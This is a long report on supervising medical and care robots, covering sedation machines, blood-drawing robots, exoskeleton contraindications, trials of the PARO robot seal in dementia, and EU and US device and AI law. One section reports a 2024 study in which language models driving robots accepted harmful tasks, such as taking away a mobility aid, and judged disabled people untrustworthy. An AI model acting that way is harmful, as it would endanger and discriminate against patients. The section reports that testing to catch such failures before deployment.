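Hospitals have already tried a sedation machine, Sedasys, for which the regulator specified both which patients it could be used on and which professional had to be on hand. Johnson & Johnson designed it to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during examinations of the bowel and stomach. In the United States, an anaesthesia professional usually gives propofol, because slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. Sedasys let the doctor and nurse doing the examination give it themselves. The machine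 tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the readings suggested that the sedation was too deep, it reduced or stopped the drug.

The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, although its advisory panel had supported approval. The company appealed, and in 2013 the FDA approved the machine only for adults who were healthy or had mild illness, and who were having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract under minimal to moderate sedation. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available, but did not have to be in the room.

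This last condition is more precise than simply requiring a physician. The gastroenterologist performing the examination was already present, but a doctor with both hands on an endoscope is badly placed to rescue a patient who has stopped breathing, and may not have performed such a rescue recently. The FDA asked for someone with the relevant skill and allowed that person to be elsewhere in the building.

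Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales. The conditions on its use may have made it harder to sell, though poor sales are little evidence of whether those conditions made patients safer. Hospitals with anaesthetists nearby could easily meet the staffing condition, but they already had people who could give propofol. Small clinics without anaesthetists had more to gain from the machine but could not use it. Patients who were seriously ill or wanted to be fully asleep needed an anaesthetist anyway. A strict rule about who must be nearby can therefore remove much of the reason for automating the task, even if the rule is right.

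### Robots that draw blood

Taking blood is a simpler procedure, and the person who takes over from the robot need not be a physician. A nurse or phlebotomist (a technician who specialises in drawing blood) can withdraw the needle, press on the puncture and try again by hand. This makes robotic blood drawing a promising task for one member of staff to oversee.

In 2020, engineers at Rutgers University reported the first human trial of a handheld device that finds a vein by ultrasound and inserts the needle automatically. It succeeded in 87% of attempts across all 31 participants and 97% among the 25 whose veins were easy to reach, so its success rate must have been much lower for the other six. Human staff also find it hardest to draw blood from patients like these six, so a clinic using the robot would still need its most skilled phlebotomists to treat them, and would have to give those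 phlebotomists enough practice to stay skilled.

The trial was small and did not test whether one person could safely supervise several devices at once, which is where most of the savings would come from. Two patients could need help at the same time, for instance if one fainted while another's needle had missed the vein, and a supervisor who could handle either problem alone might not be able to handle both.

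### What approval can cover

A surgeon can approve a bone cut in detail because the plan exists before the robot moves. Software like that of Kim and colleagues works out its next movements from the video every few seconds, so she can approve the goal, the patient and the limits in advance, but not the instrument's path. As robots move from fixed plans to learned behaviour, advance approval therefore covers less of what the robot will do, and someone has to make more of the decisions during the operation. The keypresses in the rabbit experiment are one way to do this. The surgeon gives up control of each movement but still decides when to go from lifting the appendix to cutting it, which cannot be undone.

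A surgeon who is present can still miss something important. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, point out that a console gives the surgeon rich visual detail but can weaken the signals from the rest of the room. Anaesthetists, nurses and bedside assistants therefore remain indispensable. If a robotic arm is pressing on the patient's shoulder, the nurse beside the table is more likely to see it than the surgeon looking into the viewer, so the nurse must also be able to stop the arm.

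Marano and colleagues suggest asking, for each stage of an operation, who may act and who can recognise, stop or recover from a failure. Their framework is untested, but the question is useful because the answer can change within minutes. An arrangement that works well during routine dissection may fail when a vessel starts to bleed, because stopping the robot does not stop the bleeding.

A hospital that let a robot remove gallbladders by itself would therefore need to name the surgeon who would finish by hand and say how quickly she must be able to reach the patient. She might be in the next room during a slow step on a stable patient, but she should be at the table with her gloves on while the robot is cutting near an artery.

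## For which patients may a robot be too risky?

A supervisor beside the robot cannot protect every patient. A therapist can stop an exoskeleton within a second or two, but a bone weak enough to break under an ordinary step will already have broken. Some patients should therefore not use certain robots, however good the supervision. Engineers and doctors can usually explain how a robot would injure a body. Predicting whom a robot will frighten or upset is much harder, and most of the evidence on that comes from one robot, the PARO seal.

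### Bodies a robot can injure

Users of the ReWalk, the exoskeleton in the veterans' trial, walk with crutches. The Lokomat, a clinic-based gait trainer from the Swiss company Hocoma, holds the patient in a harness over a treadmill while motorised braces move the hips and knees through a walking pattern. The manufacturers list many of the same contraindications for the two machines.

| Patient's condition | ReWalk | Lokomat | How the injury happens |
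|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile or broken bone | Unhealed fractures, unstable spine, poor bone density | Unhealed fractures, unstable spine, severe osteoporosis | A normal step loads the bone beyond its strength |
| Body weight | Above 100 kg | Above 135 kg | The frame, motors or harness may not hold the patient |
| Damaged skin | Pressure sores | Open wounds on the legs or trunk | Straps and cuffs press and rub on the wound |
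| Stiff muscles or joints | Severe spasticity, marked contractures | Severe fixed contractures | The motor pushes against a limb that will not give |
| Heart and circulation | Severe heart, lung or circulatory disease | Heart conditions that rule out training, circulatory problems | Blood pressure falls or surges while the patient is upright |
| Behaviour and understanding | Psychiatric or cognitive problems that interfere with using the device | Severe cognitive deficits, aggression, temporary psychosis | The patient fights the machine or cannot report pain |

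The rule about bone health affects the people who most want an exoskeleton, because paralysed legs lose bone when they no longer carry weight. Someone with no feeling in the legs may also not notice a fracture and keep walking on it. Screening for bone density did not prevent the stress fracture in the ReWalk trial.

Spasticity is involuntary muscle tightening. If a thigh muscle tightens while the motor is bending the knee, the joint bears both forces. Software can stop the motor when it detects resistance, but by then the joint has already taken some of the load. A joint with a contracture, a permanent loss of part of its range of motion, resists at the same point in every step, so a small strain can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

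Changes in blood pressure are a less obvious danger. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years may faint on standing because blood pools in the legs. The harness would then hold them upright when they need to lie flat. In a patient with an injury high in the spinal cord, a strap that pinches skin they cannot feel may set off a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure.

Reports of injuries fit these explanations, though studies count the injuries poorly. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events During the Use of Stationary Gait Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 studies with 985 participants. Eighteen of the studies reported adverse events. The robots had caused at least 169 of these events, in between 79 and 124 people, and the reports were too vague to narrow that range. Damage to skin and soft tissue was most common, followed by injuries to muscles and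 joints, and some patients had changes in blood pressure. The reviewers attributed the joint injuries largely to misalignment, where the robot's knee bends at a slightly different point from the patient's.

None of this evidence shows how many patients on the contraindication lists would be harmed, because researchers exclude them from trials. We don't need a trial to know that walking on an unhealed fracture is dangerous. The risk is uncertain in intermediate cases, such as moderate bone loss, where any cut-off will exclude some people who would have walked safely.

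A contraindication can also mean that the manufacturer has not yet tested its robot on those patients. ReWalk's contraindications include severe neurological conditions other than spinal cord injury, such as multiple sclerosis. In 2022 the FDA cleared a different exoskeleton, the EksoNR, for people with multiple sclerosis to use in rehabilitation. The diagnosis alone therefore does not make robotic walking too dangerous, although the ReWalk may still be unsafe for these patients because the devices differ and a therapist supervises the EksoNR. Strength, balance and fatigue probably matter more than the diagnosis, and a therapist can test those.

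Even a robot that doesn't move a patient's limbs can pose a physical risk. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, reviewed 29 papers and found concern about infection, because PARO's fur is hard to clean and cannot go in a washing machine. This matters most for patients with weak immune systems. At a British hospital, PARO stayed within the benchmark for cleanliness over nine months under an infection-control protocol, although staff found the cleaning long and onerous. Hospitals should therefore give staff time to clean the robot between patients, or keep it away from the few patients for whom even a clean one is a concern.

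### The robot seal and the agitated resident

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. In the first group, a research assistant gave each resident the seal with a scripted introduction, left them alone with it for 15 minutes, then collected it, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with PARO's robotic features switched off, making it a plush toy. The third group received their usual care.

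Over the ten weeks, residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the toy did. On video, they also showed slightly more pleasure and slightly less agitation than residents in usual care, but the robot did not do significantly better than the toy on either measure. Care staff's questionnaire ratings of agitation did not differ between the groups. Many staff left the forms unfinished, so the ratings may have missed a real difference.

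The same videos contain some of the best evidence that PARO can upset people. In weeks one and five, residents with the seal showed more anger than those in usual care, and in week five they also showed more than those with the toy. The differences were small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, and were no longer significant by week ten. Moyle and colleagues watched the recordings again and found that the anger came from a small group of residents and was not directed at the seal. Some were annoyed because PARO had interrupted them, while others disliked having it taken away or the way other residents kept handling it.

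The researchers still call this a potential adverse effect, which seems right. But their explanation concerns how staff ran the sessions more than any type of patient. A research assistant following a timetable had less freedom than a care worker would have had to come back later if a resident was busy.

The best-known restriction on PARO's use is a recommendation to limit it to people with low to moderate agitation. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018) made it in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, a follow-up analysis of which of the 138 residents assigned to the seal had responded well. The strongest result was that residents with the most severe agitation at the start were also more agitated at week ten. Residents with milder agitation engaged with the seal more, and those with milder dementia showed more pleasure.

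That recommendation goes further than the analysis can support. People who are very agitated tend to be agitated two months later, with or without a robot, so the main result would probably have appeared among residents who never had PARO. Jones and colleagues analysed only the PARO group. Comparing its most agitated residents with equally agitated residents in the trial's usual-care group would have shown whether the robot made them worse, helped them or had no effect. The links with a good response were also very weak, explaining less than a tenth of the differences between residents.

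### Severe dementia is a different matter

Severe agitation and severe dementia are different conditions, so this doesn't imply that PARO suits only people in the early stages of dementia. Someone with advanced dementia may sit silently all afternoon, while someone with a much better memory may pace the corridor and shout.

Norwegian trials of PARO, a robotic seal, found a benefit in severe dementia. Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, describe one in which trained nurses led group sessions in nursing homes. Participants with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication than the control group. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, report that the effect on quality of life was not significant across all participants (p = 0.12)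 but was among those with severe dementia (p = 0.008). A result that appears only in a subgroup can easily be due to chance and needs repeating, but these findings give little reason to keep PARO from patients with severe dementia.

The Norwegian and Australian sessions also differed in ways that could explain the results. In Norway, a nurse could place the seal in someone's lap, name it and guide a hand to its fur. In Australia, a resident with severe dementia was alone with an object they might not know what to do with. Hung and colleagues found mixed results in other research. In some studies people with milder impairment did better, while in others people with moderate or severe dementia improved. Researchers also used different scales and cut-offs for "severe", so the word may describe quite different patients from one study to another.

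### The average effect, at home and in hospital

On average, PARO seems to calm people slightly, if at all. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, combined randomised trials and found that PARO reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61) but had no significant effect on depression. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports a later pooled analysis of several kinds of robot, which found a reduction in agitation of 0.38 and an effect on depression close to zero.

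Kim and Jeon searched for trials up to April 2026. For agitation, they combined four PARO trials with 484 participants and found the same effect, 0.32, but they used a more cautious method for small numbers of trials, and their interval (−0.07 to 0.71) includes zero. For depression, seven trials of various robots with 620 participants gave an effect of 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49), which is also not significant. They rated the certainty of both results as very low.

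They also estimated that the effect on agitation in a new care home could plausibly range from 0.26 standard deviations worse to 0.89 better. A manager who buys a seal therefore can't assume that it will calm the residents, and has to watch whether it does. Even if the home's residents improve on average, a few could still get worse.

In hospital, PARO's benefit over human company was brief. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, enrolled patients with dementia, delirium or both. Delirium is sudden confusion that comes and goes, often during an acute illness. Forty-five patients had two one-hour sessions with PARO, and 42 spent the same time with a research assistant.

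The two groups began with agitation scores of 9.3 and 9.4. After 20 minutes the score had fallen to 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant, a significant difference. The PARO group's score stayed lower for the rest of the hour, but not significantly. Pain scores on the first day were also lower with PARO, at 1.64 against 2.28 after 20 minutes and 0.9 against 1.8 after an hour, but this advantage did not last into the second day. Because the assistant's company also calmed patients, comparing each patient before and after PARO would have overstated the robot's effect.

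### Fear, delusions and attachment

Clinicians have other psychological reasons to keep a patient away from a robot, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

| Concern | Main basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear or dislike of the robot | Data | Reports of fear, anger and refusal in several PARO studies |
| Severe agitation | Data, but on benefit | Poor response, with no comparison group |
| Delirium | Clinical caution | One small trial that mixed delirium with dementia |
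| Psychosis | Clinical caution | Delusions rose in one study and fell in another |
| Suicidal thinking | Clinical caution | Not an outcome in the PARO trials |
| Strong attachment | Some data | Distress or low mood after losing the robot |
| Taking the robot for a living being | Clinical caution | Therapists' observations |

Fear is the reason best supported by staff observations. Hung and colleagues list sessions in which the robotic seal PARO provoked anger, fearfulness, wandering or agitation, and suggest that some of the people affected may have had bad experiences with animals. In one study, about one person in ten refused to interact with the seal. Others became more agitated when staff tried to engage them against their wishes. PARO's power switch is hidden between the tail fins and residents did not know how to turn it off, so a frightened resident who cannot leave the chair depends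 on someone else to take the seal away.

Trials provide little evidence about what happens to frightened patients, because researchers usually exclude them. In *Social robots in advanced dementia*, Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015) excluded people who feared the robot. Therapists in a Madrid nursing home used robots in sessions twice a week for three months. The first phase included 101 residents, most with moderate to severe dementia, of whom 33 worked with PARO, 30 with NAO and 38 with ordinary therapy materials. Excluding frightened people was kind and sensible, but it means the study cannot show whether their fear would have faded or how much harm it would have done.

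Apathy improved in both robot groups, but delusions increased in the NAO group and irritability increased in the PARO group. In a second phase, the PARO group scored worse on quality of life. A clinician would want to know about results like these before giving a robot to someone with psychosis, but they are weak evidence. The researchers tested many symptoms without correcting for the number of tests, so a few chance findings are likely. Among 20 people at the attached day centre, irritability improved with NAO.

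Kim and Jeon, by contrast, describe a four-month trial of Joy for All robot pets in care homes in which delusions fell, along with anxiety and depression. These data therefore don't show that robots make delusions worse in dementia, and trials in dementia are even weaker evidence about schizophrenia. Moyle and colleagues excluded residents with a serious, persistent mental illness.

The clinical worry about psychosis is still reasonable. A patient who believes that people are spying on him may react badly to a machine that has sensors and turns towards him when he speaks. Even healthy people can suspect a robot of spying. Birks, Bodak and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, report that some staff at an Australian facility thought PARO might be recording them and would not talk near it. A clinician who knows the content of a patient's delusions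 can judge this risk better than one who knows only the diagnosis, because a patient with a different delusion, such as that his food is poisoned, might enjoy the seal.

The state of a patient with delirium may change within hours, so someone who enjoyed the robot seal in the morning may see it as a rat at night. The hospital trial is somewhat reassuring because participants held the robot, smiled at it and agreed to its return, but the published results do not separate patients with delirium from those with dementia alone. It makes sense to keep someone nearby during the session and to decide afresh each time whether to use the robot.

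A robot seal is unlikely to make anyone suicidal, but it could lead staff to check less often on a patient who already has suicidal thoughts. They may see a withdrawn patient stroking the seal and assume she is in good company. A robot that talks may also miss or mishandle what she tells it. Neither risk is a reason to keep all depressed patients away from all robots. The therapists in Birks and colleagues' study thought residents with depression responded well to PARO. However, the robot should not replace any visit that a suicidal patient would otherwise have had.

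### When the patient loves the robot

Attachment to a robot harms patients mainly when the robot is taken away. Hung and colleagues cite one study in which depressive symptoms had increased several weeks after researchers removed PARO. *Addressing Potential Pitfalls of SAR Assistance on the Aging Population* (Nault, Smith and Baillie, 2023) describes older adults who found it hard to part with PARO after 24 hours, including one who slept badly for several days. None of these adults had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, so losing a robot can also distress patients who are cognitively healthy.

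Nault and colleagues also worry about problems that start before the patient and robot part. A patient might stay at home because she thinks the robot would miss her, or stop inviting friends because she is embarrassed for them to see it. These are arguments from a position paper, not findings, and they apply more to people living alone than to care home residents. A visiting nurse can easily check for such problems, for instance by asking when the patient last went out.

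A patient's strong attachment to a robot is a better reason to plan for its departure than to refuse it. A care home that borrows a robot seal for three months should know from the first day what it will offer residents after the seal leaves. It should also plan for breakdowns, since the seal's absence can distress a resident whether the cause is a research protocol or a flat battery.

People who cannot tell a robot from an animal pose a harder problem, because they may be the ones who enjoy the robot most. Birks and colleagues interviewed three recreational therapists, who noticed that residents with dementia responded more to the robotic seal PARO than others did, and that some of them seemed not to understand that it wasn't real. The residents who dismissed it tended to be more mentally able. One therapist concluded that PARO was a therapeutic tool but not "for everybody". A rule against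 giving PARO to anyone who takes it for a real seal would exclude many of the residents who enjoy it.

The therapists had used the seal for about four months and wanted it to succeed, so they may have noticed smiles more readily than distress. The mistaken belief that the seal is alive can also be harmful. A resident may worry that nobody feeds it, lie awake because it has no mother, or grieve when it goes still. Whether staff may go along with the belief is partly a question of consent and honesty. The risk depends on what the belief leads the resident to feel and do, which staff can observe. Residents who are distressed by the belief need more protection than those who talk to the seal contentedly.

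### Harm, or just less benefit?

These studies identify several groups who might gain less from PARO, but none establishes a criterion for predicting who will be harmed. Jones and colleagues measured who responded well, and a patient can respond poorly without being harmed. Moyle and colleagues found that a few residents became angrier, but they attribute this to interruptions and sharing, which no screening test would have revealed.

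The most plausible warning signs are a known fear of animals and a bad first reaction to the robot. In the Japanese group homes, Inoue and colleagues screened for both, and before anyone met the robot seal, they asked staff whether any candidate disliked animals or plush toys. Only six of the 98 people who had agreed to take part failed to meet the entry criteria. No harm was reported, which may mean the screening worked, but there was no comparison with unscreened residents, so it is also possible that few would have been harmed anyway.

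Staff should treat a risk of harm differently from the prospect of less benefit. They should not hold a session with a resident who is likely to panic, but they can try one with a resident who will probably gain little, since a trial takes a quarter of an hour and perhaps causes some irritation. A rule that treats severe agitation as a contraindication excludes residents who will probably gain little as if they were likely to panic.

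### Children

A robot may not fit a child's body. Users of the ReWalk must be at least about 160 cm tall, which rules out most children, but the Lokomat has smaller leg braces for them. A child can also outgrow a robot's settings between courses of treatment, so that the robot's joints no longer line up with the child's.

The psychological evidence is thin and mixed. Kim and Jeon report a trial in which a robot modestly reduced children's distress while staff inserted an intravenous line (an effect of 0.37), and another in which children with a NAO robot had a large fall in the stress hormone cortisol. But in a study of healthy children who had been through a stressful social task, positive feelings dropped more with a robot than without one (−0.52). Results varied so much across six studies of stress and pain, which included some adults, that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range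 from serious harm to great benefit.

Five trials tested whether humanoid and similar robots improve autistic children's social skills. They had only 151 participants in total, and the combined effect was not significant. The trials cannot show which children would be scared of a robot or fixate on one, as the speech therapists expected some to. Until someone studies those children, a clinician has little evidence beyond how a child reacts to noise, novelty and sudden movement. A short hospital procedure is probably the safest place to try a robot, because a parent and a nurse are already there and the child will not have time to grow attached to it.

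### When the robot is the problem

Some risks that seem specific to a group of patients come from a fault in the robot. Developers have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to interpret requests and choose a robot's actions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports two sets of tests on such models.

In the first, researchers gave the models personal characteristics of the people a robot would meet and looked for changes in the output. The output changed strongly, particularly in ableist and racist directions. For example, models labelled "mute" people as untrustworthy but did not label able-bodied people that way. In the second, the researchers requested tasks involving physical harm, abuse or crime, sometimes openly and sometimes by implication. Every model accepted at least one seriously harmful task or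 ranked it as feasible. The harmful instructions included taking away a person's mobility aid.

Both failures could harm patients on a rehabilitation ward. A stroke can leave a patient unable to speak, and a robot whose software treated her as untrustworthy might discount her attempts to signal pain. If a robot tidied away a walking frame at a visitor's request, a patient could fall, and that risk would not appear on any list of contraindications.

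The researchers tested the text that models produced, not how robots behaved among patients. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024, so the failure rates are out of date. The method still applies, and they recommend using such tests before deployment and regularly during it. A hospital could run them on the exact model inside the robot it plans to buy, and again after each software update.

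If a robot fails, it would be wrong to respond by barring disabled patients from using it. They would lose the robot's help because of someone else's defective product. The robot should stay off the ward until the developer has fixed it. This also protects disabled visitors and staff, whom patient screening would not cover.

### Patients turned away by mistake

A clinician who rejects a suitable patient also does harm, but that harm is harder to see. A fracture in an exoskeleton leads to an incident report, while nobody files a report about a patient who could have walked in one but was turned away. Clinicians who expect blame only for accepting unsuitable patients will tend to exclude too many people.

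Care providers can also adopt exclusion rules from research without a good reason. Moyle and colleagues excluded residents with a terminal illness or unremitting pain, which was reasonable because their ten-week trial needed participants who could finish it. But the therapists in Birks and colleagues' study saw a dying resident use PARO to talk about how she felt, and in the hospital trial, pain scores were lower with the seal on the first day. A care home that copied Moyle and colleagues' criteria would deny the seal to some of the people it might comfort most.

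The same therapists described a man who kept yelling for help. He stopped when he saw the seal, spent the session touching it, and was still quiet 20 minutes after it had gone. If he counted as severely agitated, he would not have been given the seal under the rule that Jones and colleagues proposed, although one case does not refute a study of 138 residents. Residents who are wary at first could also miss out if the seal is not offered again. In Birks and colleagues' study, some of them came forward and stroked it when a therapist brought it back. Offering the robot once more is different from pressing it on someone who has said no, which can increase agitation.

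How much an excluded patient loses depends on what they get instead. In the Australian trial, the plush toy did about as well as PARO for pleasure and agitation, and Moyle and colleagues suggest using a soft toy where money is short. A resident who is afraid of the moving seal but content with a still one loses very little. For someone with a paralysed leg, the alternative to a gait trainer may be two therapists moving the leg by hand, and the clinic may not have two therapists available.

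The harm from wrongly admitting a patient varies even more. If a robot seal upsets someone, staff can take it away within a minute and the person will probably recover within hours, but a broken hip may never fully heal. This difference in recoverability, meaning how far people can notice, stop and undo a failure before it does lasting harm, justifies different precautions. Staff can let most people try a companion robot, staying close the first time and stopping at the first sign of distress. They should ask again at each session, since a resident who liked the robot once may not want it the next time. Patients need the scan and the physical examination before they take their first step with a machine that loads bones and joints.

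## What do law and regulation require?

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires a physician to be present whenever a robot treats a patient. Device law mainly binds manufacturers, who must state what a robot is for and which patients should not use it. The hospital and national or state rules for the health professions mostly determine who orders the robot, who stands beside it and who may refuse it.

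### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

The best-known political statement on supervising medical robots is the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament considered it vital to respect "the principle of the supervised autonomy of robots", meaning that the initial planning of treatment and the final decision to carry it out must always stay with a human surgeon. It also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots.

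The principle fits a robot that mills bone to an approved plan better than it fits software that works out the robot's movements during the operation. It covers only surgery, so it does not apply to a therapist who sets the limits for an exercise robot.

Members stressed the importance of a driver's reaction time when the driver unexpectedly has to take over from a self-driving car. They included no similar passage about surgeons, who can face the same problem.

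Members thought robots could take over automated tasks and give staff more time for diagnosis and planning treatment. But they described human contact as fundamental to care, warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise it, and called for special attention to emotional attachment among children, older people and people with disabilities. They did not propose requiring clinicians to supervise companion robots. The closest they came was a general principle that humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times.

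The resolution is not binding, so a hospital would not break any law merely by ignoring its principle of supervised autonomy. The treaty article behind the resolution lets the Parliament ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, and the Commission can decline if it gives reasons. Members also asked the Commission to explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but this never became law.

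### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU adopted binding rules on human oversight in 2024, in the AI Act. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with safeguards that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

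- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or action without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it has done;
- stop it in a safe state.

The safe-state requirement matters for robots that carry weight. For example, a stop button that made an exoskeleton's knees go limp would be unlikely to meet it, because the wearer could fall.

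Article 14 is a rule about design, so it does not by itself give a therapist authority to refuse a robot her employer wants her to use. Article 26 comes closer because it requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions physicians, and hospitals remain free to organise their own staff, so a nurse or physiotherapist could fill the role.

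These duties do not apply to medical robots yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Applies from | Rule | Robots affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The system must make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Robots that interact directly with people |
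| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Robots that infer feelings from a face or voice |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including human oversight | Most medical robots that use AI |

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* sets out the two-part test behind the word "most" in the last row. The AI must be a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside body to assess the product. Some devices in the lowest risk class do not meet the second condition because their manufacturers self-certify them.

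The 2026 amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. A manufacturer might describe an arm-exercise robot's prompts to lift higher as performance optimisation, but a wrong prompt could injure a patient's shoulder, so the feature should still count.

A larger gap concerns robots already on sale. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The hospital's duties do not apply to such a model either. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A robot with frequent software updates will probably lose the exemption sooner than one that rarely changes, but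 a robot bought in 2029 may still not meet Article 14.

The Commission can also stop parts of the Act from applying where device law already gives equal protection, and it must specify these parts by August 2027. Under the European Union's amendments, this power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight but not the hospital's duty to assign a competent overseer.

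According to Taylor Wessing, industry associations lobbied for device law to be the only route for AI requirements, and the Parliament proposed something similar, but the final compromise kept requirements under both device law and the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess devices, notes in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that manufacturers will still go through one integrated assessment for both sets of requirements.

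The compromise may not last, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make device law the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Parliament is expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union. If the proposal passes, Article 14 could lose much of its direct effect on medical robots before it applies to them.

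The one duty hospitals have now is to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems, taking into account the patients those staff use the systems on. The amendments softened this duty too, and a hospital need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

### Intended purpose and contraindications in Europe

The main law for medical robots in Europe today is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Its central concept is the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. The instructions must specify the indications, the contraindications, the target patients and the intended users. This requirement is why manufacturers of exoskeletons and gait trainers list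 limits on bone density and body weight.

Manufacturers cannot use such a list as a substitute for a safer machine. The regulation requires them first to remove or reduce risks through design, then to add protective measures such as alarms, and only then to rely on warnings, contraindications and user training. If a gait robot could detect a stiff knee and stop in time, a line in the manual about stiff knees would not be enough. The same order of priority limits how far a manufacturer can rely on a therapist's attention.

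The regulation leaves the clinician's role to national law. Member states may require a prescription for a device, restrict its use to certain professionals, or require professional counselling for patients who use it. Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices, for example, allows only people with the necessary training or experience to use them. Hospitals in two member states can therefore own the same robot, with the same CE mark and contraindications, and face different rules about who may use it.

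### What an American prescription requires

In the United States, most new medical robots reach the market through FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as the ReWalk exoskeleton did in 2014. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

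Each authorisation comes with indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients that the device is for. They can also specify who must be present and where the device may be used. Under the ReWalk's original indications, patients with injuries from the middle of the back downwards could walk with a specially trained companion, while those with slightly higher injuries could use the device only in rehabilitation institutions. The sedation machine Sedasys required an anaesthesia professional on hand. The FDA can therefore require a particular kind of supervision when it thinks a device needs it, and the supervisor doesn't have to be a physician.

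Many medical robots are prescription devices, which federal rules define as devices that are safe only under the supervision of a practitioner licensed under state law to direct their use. The label typically "restricts this device to sale by or on the order of a physician". Where state law allows other licensed practitioners to order a device, the manufacturer can name them on the label instead.

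Under these rules, the device is not for general sale because its use requires supervision, but the prescription rule sets no number of visits, maximum distance from the patient or review date. A physician who orders an exoskeleton for home use meets the condition of sale by ordering it. Whether she should see the patient again in a month depends on her profession's standards, which state licensing boards and courts enforce, and on any conditions the FDA attached to that device.

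A contraindication on an American label does not bind the physician either, so the label does not settle whether a device is suitable for a patient. Congress has barred the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes a legally marketed device for a condition outside its indications. A physician could lawfully order a ReWalk for a patient with multiple sclerosis, which the manufacturer lists as a contraindication, but would need a good explanation if the patient fell. This freedom has some value because some contraindications reflect only a lack of testing.

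Japan has been more explicit about the physician's role. In a 2018 notice on programs that use AI to support diagnosis and treatment, the health ministry stated that the physician makes the judgement and bears final responsibility for it. The notice is based on a law that reserves medical practice for physicians. It is closer to the World Medical Association's "physician-in-the-loop" than anything in European or American device law, but it covers only medical decisions, so a care worker can still lead gymnastics with the robot Pepper.

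### When is a companion robot a medical device?

PARO and the cheaper Joy for All robot pets do similar things for people with dementia, but American law treats them differently. PARO has been on the market since 2009 as a class II medical device, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Joy for All cats and dogs are consumer products that anyone can buy online.

Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer claims it does. In both the United States and the EU, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or for certain related purposes. A robot cat sold "for company" is a consumer product, but the same cat sold "to reduce agitation in dementia" is probably a medical device. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device rules against low-risk products for general wellness. Under this policy, a manufacturer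 can say that a robot helps people relax, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder.

Under this approach, regulators don't have to inspect every toy that might cheer up a patient. But the label has little to do with how people use the robot. If a care home gives a consumer robot cat to its most agitated resident every afternoon, it is using the cat as a therapeutic device, though the cat has had no clinical evaluation and comes with no list of contraindications. American nursing homes must report serious injuries from medical devices to the manufacturer, and deaths to the FDA as well, but they have no such duty for a consumer robot.

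This gap is tolerable for a robot cat because the likely harms are small, but it is more worrying for a robot that talks. A manufacturer can sell a conversational robot to lonely older people without making any medical claim, even while knowing that some buyers will tell it about chest pain or thoughts of suicide.

Other laws fill part of the gap in Europe. Consumer safety law requires manufacturers to consider older and disabled users. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, so a companion robot that infers sadness from a resident's face may fall under the human-oversight rules from December 2027, eight months before medical robots do. The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a robot that only detects pain would not be covered on this basis. The duty to make clear that a system is AI already applies. Whether this is obvious must be judged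 partly by who will use the system, since a plastic face may not make it obvious enough to someone with dementia.

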